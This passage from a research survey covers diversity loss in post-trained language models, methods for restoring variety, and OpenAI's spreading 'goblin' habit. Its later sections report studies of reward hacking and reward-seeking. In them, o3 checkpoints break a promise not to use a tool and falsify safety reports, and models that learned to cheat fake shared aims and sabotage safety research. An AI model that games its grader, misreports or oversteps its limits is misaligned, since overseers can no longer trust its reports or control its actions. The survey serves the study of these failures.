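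*Narrative Flattening* (2026), which tracks fiction through similar stages, cites an earlier study by West and Potts that found original models did better than finished ones at tasks that call for unpredictable output, including creative writing. The contrast with the 97% may come from what each study counted, since a judge that reads one story at a time rewards polish and can't penalise repetition across stories.

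Some lost variety is harmless because it consisted of mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct responses, 83% of the drop in variety remained on a test of following exact instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

### Models that vary too much

A model's responses can also be too varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares a model with the people it should resemble, using the probability that two independent responses to a prompt match. The collision ratio is the model's probability divided by the people's. If people choose "begin" 60% of the time and one alternative 40% of the time, two of their responses match with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If a model chooses "begin" 98.3% of the time, two of its responses match with probability 0.97, so the ratio is 1.86. A ratio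 below 1 means that the model's responses vary more than people's do.

On questions from three large social surveys, three of the four models tested had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where the researchers measured structural similarity, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's programs differed from each other more than people's did. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought the ratios closer to 1, whether they started above or below it.

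Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two chances is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the people's distribution to the model's. If the divergence is 0.01, the gap is at most 0.1. Imitation therefore brings a model's variety closer to that of its examples, which doesn't necessarily reduce it. The large loss of variety in Olmo's Think version fits this account.

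For a survey, the right amount of variety is the amount in the population. A developer who wants better poems than most people write has no equivalent target to match, and copying human variety would also copy human clichés.

### Paying for difference

A developer can instead reward a response for differing from others. Creativity requires value as well as novelty, so this training could reward responses that are new but have no value. Two cases from older research on exploration show when rewarding difference works.

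Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley proposed novelty search, in which a program ignores the goal and favours behaviour unlike its archived earlier attempts. This can solve a maze in which heading straight for the exit leads to a dead end. The walls help because they limit where an agent can end up, so once it has tried the easy places, only harder ones are new.

The "noisy TV" is the opposite case. An agent rewarded for seeing things it can't predict stops exploring when it finds a television showing random channels, and watches that instead. Text is more like the television than the maze, because there are endless meaningless sentences, each of them new.

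A bonus for rarity fails this test if every response is eligible for it. Suppose an ordinary letter has a log-probability of −200 and a string of random words has one of −2,000. A bonus of 0.01 times the negative log-probability gives the letter 2 points and the random words 20.

Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, therefore give such a bonus only to correct answers. When every answer could earn it, results improved on a number puzzle with many solutions but got worse on mathematics problems with few. Restricting the bonus to correct answers improved both accuracy and the chance of solving a problem within several attempts, by up to 6.7% on a mathematics competition. The method needs a checker to exclude nonsense, and letters and poems don't have one.

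Sinha and colleagues divide each response's reward by the share of its group that reached the same outcome. If six of eight poems are of one kind (P) and two are of another (Q), and all score 1, each P gets 1.33 and each Q gets 4. On a small grid with four equally good destinations, ordinary training settled on one, while this method covered all four.

In the long run, the method makes each outcome's probability proportional to its reward. A poem that scores 4 would therefore appear half as often as one that scores 8, which may be too often. The method also needs a rule for deciding when two outcomes count as the same. If changing a comma is enough to make a new poem, all eight poems count as unique and the division changes nothing.

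*Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, 2026) defines difference by features that readers care about. Its method, DivLM, first trains a model on 18 million tokens of fiction and then restores part of its ability to follow instructions. During reinforcement learning, the model writes ten stories for each prompt. An LLM judge labels each story with one of nine genres, three styles and three tones, and picks out the names. A story gets a higher reward when fewer of the other nine share its labels and names. For example, if five of the ten are horror stories, each of those five gets 0.625 for genre, while a lone romance gets 1.

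A story receives this diversity reward only if it passes at least two of three basic checks: following the prompt, containing no commentary, and reaching an ending. Incoherent or malformed stories get −1. Like the constraint penalty in RLMR, these rules prevent a high score on one quality from making up for failure on another.

The researchers compared DivLM with two earlier methods on Llama-3.1-8B. DQO rewards quality together with distance between embeddings. DDPO changes DPO to give more weight to preferred responses that are unusual for their prompt. The researchers also tested a version of DivLM that used only embedding distance as its diversity reward. People rated sets of five stories on a scale from 1 to 5.

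| Method | Basic quality | Varied genre, style, tone and names | Embedding distance | Quality, rated by people | Variety, rated by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.125 | – | – |
| DQO | 0.98 | 0.38 | 0.135 | 4.01 | 2.82 |
| DDPO | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.236 | 1.79 | 2.95 |
| DivLM with distance | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.230 | – | – |
| DivLM | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.226 | 4.02 | 3.87 |

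DDPO's stories were the farthest apart in embedding distance, but only 1.7% of them were complete, and people didn't find them very varied. This resembles the noisy TV problem, although DDPO might have done better in its original set-up. The version of DivLM that rewarded distance produced stories about as far apart as the full method's, but it scored lower than the original model for varied style. Embedding distance can therefore rise without an increase in the kinds of variety that readers notice.

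DivLM has an advantage in the third column because it was trained on that measure, so the human ratings are better evidence. They support the claim that DivLM increases variety while preserving quality. Solati Dehkordi and Lampos don't claim to have improved creativity in the broader sense, and their reward doesn't measure it. The reward increases when the model gives the doctor a different name, but not when it writes a better plot. Developers can't easily add a term for plot quality, because judges often disagree with people about which story is better.

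Novelty search also compares each attempt with an archive of earlier ones, while DivLM compares a story with the nine others in its group. If a policy picked at random from 100 stock stories, a given story would have a duplicate in its group only 9% of the time, so the reward would do little to encourage stories outside those 100. Retellings of ten different famous stories could also score well, because DivLM doesn't compare them with published work.

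### Asking for several answers

Users can get more variety without any new training. In verbalized sampling, Zhang and colleagues ask a model for five responses and the probability of each. They argue that a model whose range of outputs has narrowed will give its most likely joke when asked for one, but that asking for a distribution of jokes produces something closer to what the model learned before human feedback.

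They tested ten models or so on poems, stories and jokes. The scores below measure differences in meaning, with a maximum of 100:

| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | 11.4 | 22.2 | 30.0 |
| Five responses | 18.3 | 29.6 | 58.8 |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 | 34.7 | 62.5 |

Asking for five responses accounts for 59% to 89% of the gain, and the probabilities add the rest. People also rated the sets with probabilities as the most varied, though for jokes the lead over a plain list was small (3.01 against 2.93 on a four-point scale). The basic method lowered quality somewhat, but less in larger models, where having the model reason first avoided the loss.

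*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that asking models for probabilities along with their answers helped little on simple questions with many valid answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when asked for all of them and 87.2% when asked for probabilities too. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%.

Prompting doesn't reward novelty of either kind, and it leaves the user to pick out the useful answers. It also depends on what the model can still produce when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, trained models towards one side of disagreements about cultural values, such as independence against loyalty to a group. The trained side came to dominate the models' ordinary answers. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side on request, mostly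 because they could no longer recognise which answer expressed it. Training on recognition alone restored much of this ability. If style behaves like values, a model that has learned to write only gentle letters may eventually struggle to write a blunt one on request.

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) instead teaches a model when to write more freely, by fine-tuning it to insert markers that shift the following passage towards the style of the original model. Annotators judged creativity directly, rather than through a measure of distance, and found the fine-tuned model's stories more creative than the ordinary finished model's in 70.3% of cases.

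### The goblins

A reward for style can also spread a single word. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. In November 2025, users complained that the new GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the word "goblin" a few times asked to include it in the check. Its use in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and that of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases didn't seem alarming.

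After GPT-5.4 came out, the creatures became more common still, and a second investigation found that they were concentrated in responses from "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose in ChatGPT. Its instructions were to be playful and enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so on average a Nerdy response mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as any other response.

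The instructions alone might have caused some of this, so OpenAI also looked at the training. It compared responses to the same task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit. OpenAI doesn't report by how much, but the synonym example shows that a small difference can be enough. Each score may have been reasonable on its own, since a single "little goblin" can be charming, but the thousandth goblin gets the same score as the first, just as the thousandth copy of a poem does.

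Training applied this reward only under the Nerdy instructions, yet the habit appeared without them. As creature words became more common in Nerdy responses during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in the rest. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so a habit learned in one setting can carry over to another. OpenAI also describes a loop that could strengthen it:

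1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring responses contain the creature words.
3. The model uses those words more often in later training responses.
4. Some of these responses become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model that learns from the examples uses the words still more readily.

Once the training examples mention goblins, removing the original reward doesn't remove the habit. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, as well as raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were justified.

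OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 after the retirement. The company hasn't published a comparison with a model retrained without the reward, so the evidence for the loop is the timing, the audit and the contents of the data.

GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did without that personality. OpenAI employees noticed as soon as they tried the model in Codex, the company's coding tool, and OpenAI added an instruction there to suppress the mentions.

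## Models that aim at the grader

The goblin habit could have spread even if the model had no information about how OpenAI scored its responses. But a model trained on text about reinforcement learning may infer that it is being graded and predict what will score well. If it acts on those predictions, its behaviour may change when it expects a different grader or no grader at all.

### Three problems that look alike

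In reward hacking, a model raises the proxy reward without serving the intended objective, like the boat that circled a lagoon collecting points instead of finishing the race.

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when a model learns a wrong aim that matched the reward during training. The standard example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the only reward was 10 for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The reward was correct, but going right had always earned as much as going for the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough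 for the agent to collect it anywhere.

A model is reward-seeking when it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A "belief" here is information in the model that affects what it does. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which a user asked for a random odd number, while stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

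A model can have any one of these problems without the other two:

| Case | Reward hacking | Goal misgeneralisation | Reward-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boat circles for points | Yes | No | No |
| The CoinRun agent runs past the coin | No | Yes | No |
| A model enters a contest for a user and follows the format it expects the judge to reward | No | No | Yes |

The boat pursued what its training rewarded, but it had no concept of a grader. The CoinRun agent lost reward by missing the coin. It probably had no beliefs about the reward either. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that such an agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. In the contest, the user wants to satisfy the judge.

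The problems can also occur together. A model that aims at the grader's approval does what its developers want as long as the grader is right. If the grader makes a mistake or is absent, the model's aim diverges from the developers' aim, and reward-seeking becomes a case of goal misgeneralisation. Training can't easily correct this in advance, because a model that writes an honest letter for the brother's sake gets the same reward as one that writes the same letter for the score.

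### Teaching two copies opposite beliefs

A model's written reasoning sometimes reveals reward-seeking but is an unreliable measure of it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark et al., 2026) reports tests designed to bring out reward-seeking in two versions of OpenAI's o3 model. The models mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

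The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore measured how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. They trained the model on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks that treated the grader's preference as an established fact, because a capable model might disbelieve a preference stated in the prompt or recognise that it was being tested. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models behave, so the model couldn't imitate behaviour it had read about in them.

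Højmark and colleagues began with choices of programming style that have no right answer, such as two equivalent ways of building a list. If the documents establish only that the grader rewards the compact way, and the model starts using it, the model may be seeking reward, or it may have inferred that users like compact code too. They call this inference belief transfer, and it spoiled their early experiments. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, learned from the documents that EU law required a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style.

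The solution was to put the grader in conflict with somebody else. One copy of the model learns that the grader rewards compact lists and users prefer the longer form. Another copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of compact lists in the first copy − rate in the second

If the first copy writes compact lists 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows users has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero. Both copies read about both styles equally often, so the effect of familiarity with a style should cancel out.

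The researchers compared log-odds when averaging across tasks, because a rate already near 0% or 100% has little room to move further in that direction. Going from 90% to 99% multiplies the odds by 11, as does going from 50% to about 92%.

### What the gap measured

The main experiment used four checkpoints (saved versions) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour rose between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Gaps in pairs without the grader changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short Python problems, but results were mixed on longer programming exercises. Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints had learned the documents better or reasoned for longer, and found that neither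 explained the rise.

They then replaced programming style with honesty. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed the two. In the test, the model could finish its work only with a tool that it had to promise a supervisor not to use. The table gives the share of runs in which it broke the promise:

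| | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Without any of these documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did after learning that the grader rewards completion, so it may already have assumed this. A second test, in which the model could falsify safety reports, showed the same pattern. A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was honest, though its honesty depended largely on what it believed about the grader.

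The researchers tested the measure on models whose aims they knew. They trained one copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please the leadership. The measure correctly identified each copy's aim on short Python problems. But on the other three tests, the copy trained to please users slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the training hadn't fully overcome the original model's tendency to lean that way.

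They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on programming tests. On short Python problems, the mean gap for list style was 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the version trained to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had independently judged that Kimi learned reward-seeking less thoroughly. The documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that the models acquired a broader tendency to satisfy the grader.

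The rise during training comes from a single run and mostly from short coding tasks. A small gap is also hard to interpret because the model may not have absorbed the documents or may not recall them during the task.

### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves where there is nothing to hack. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) describe an experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks with exploitable tests (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, November 2025). Models that learned to cheat also pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals. Researchers call this emergent misalignment because training on one narrow fault produces much broader ones.

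This misbehavior differs from reward-seeking. A reward-seeker would sabotage research only if it expected a benefit, such as a higher score, but these models misbehaved on tests unrelated to their coding rewards. One explanation is that a model learns from its own cheating that it is the sort of assistant that breaks rules.

Inoculation prompting, the most reliable remedy that MacDiarmid and colleagues tested, fits this explanation. During training, the developer adds an instruction that permits cheating on the task. The model still learns to cheat, but because cheating is allowed, it no longer implies bad character.

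Jose and Stastny used Llama-3.3-70B to reproduce both the spread from cheating to other misbehaviour and the remedy, inoculation prompting. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and gave the model hints about how to cheat. They averaged ten measures of misbehaviour, including whether the model would frame a colleague to expand its role. Models that had learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation prompting, the scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

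Jose and Stastny also tried to instil the permission beforehand, using 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws. The model came to approve of reward hacking and defended it when challenged. Yet once it learned to cheat, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than without the documents. They suggest that documents can create a new association but don't easily break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character. In support of this, when documents linked reward hacking to judging actions by their consequences, they made models reason that way more often after learning to cheat.

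This result also matters for the grader experiment, which relies on similar documents. A model's stated beliefs may not show how deeply the documents have changed it. But Højmark and colleagues measured the models' behaviour and gave every checkpoint the same documents. If the beliefs were too shallow to affect behaviour, the gap would probably have been small at every checkpoint, so this concern is more of a reason to doubt small gaps than large ones.

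Other remedies can hide misbehaviour without removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful answers. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard test questions were misaligned. The rate was 25% when the researchers asked for answers formatted as Python text, which resembled the training data. Such cues could also trigger misbehaviour after further training on up to 10,000 good examples. Dubiński and colleagues report that MacDiarmid and colleagues saw something similar after later training on human feedback.

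Inoculation prompting had the same weakness in their experiments. A prompt that resembled the inoculation could trigger misbehaviour even if it had the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller but didn't disappear when the model learned from its own outputs, as in reinforcement learning.

Attempts to reproduce the spread on open models have had mixed results, and some models learned to cheat without becoming more broadly misaligned. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication that found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting. The type of model and the way it learns to cheat probably both affect whether the misalignment spreads.

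### Whether vaguer rewards make it worse

Most of this evidence comes from code, where tests give a model clear clues about its grader. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the tasks they studied, but note that a model trained on human feedback may be most aware of what is rewarded in conversation.

Vague graders arguably encourage reward-seeking. When a program checks the answer to 17 × 24, a model only needs to calculate correctly, and beliefs about the grader add little. A request for a letter leaves open much of what will earn a high score, so a model gains by guessing whether the judge rewards apologies, headings or length. Knowing the grading criteria can raise scores substantially. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the untrained model's score tripled when it read the medical rubrics. If the judge is another language model, the model being trained may also be good at predicting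 the judge's scores, since both have learned from similar text.

The opposing argument is that people's preferences vary too much to predict. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a frank letter and 40% a gentle one. A model that has learned only these proportions can please at most 60% of readers with one letter, and could please everyone only if it could tell which kind each reader preferred. By contrast, a correct belief about a program's tests helps the model get reward every time.

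This protection is weaker in practice because most policies aren't trained directly on the varied readers' ratings. A reward model trained on those ratings always scores the frank letter higher, even though the readers were split, and the policy then trains against that one consistent grader. Having people rate each new response preserves more of the variety, but conversations may contain clues about who is rating. Williams and colleagues showed with simulated users that a policy can learn to use such clues.

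Human judgement can also be easy to exploit even when it is hard to model. Training can reinforce flattery without the model having any beliefs about raters. Changing what such a model believes about its grader would have little effect on its flattery, whereas a reward-seeker would stop flattering once it believed the grader penalised flattery.

Extending the contrastive experiment could test these cases. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same writing prompts, using rewards from a program, a reward model, an LLM judge or fresh human ratings. They would then teach opposite beliefs about a harmless feature, such as whether a letter opens with the recipient's name, and measure the grader gap at several stages. If the gap grew fastest under the reward model and the LLM judge, vagueness would seem to encourage reward-seeking. If it stayed small under those two and grew under the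 program, the opposing case would seem stronger.

A second comparison could isolate the effect of variety among judges. One group of policies would be scored by a single judge, and another by a changing panel with the same average preferences. A smaller gap under the panel would suggest that disagreement among judges protects against reward-seeking. If the gap returned when the prompt identified the judge, that protection would depend on policies not knowing which judge would score them.

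A separate question is whether exploiting an abstract reward leads to other misbehaviour. If Jose and Stastny are right that this depends on what a model already associates with cheating, learning to pad letters may do less harm than learning to rig tests, because people rarely regard padding as dishonest. Deliberate flattery could be closer to cheating. Researchers could train one policy on a judge deliberately biased towards length and another on a judge deliberately biased towards flattery, then run the same tests for sabotage and deception on both, including prompts that resemble the training requests.
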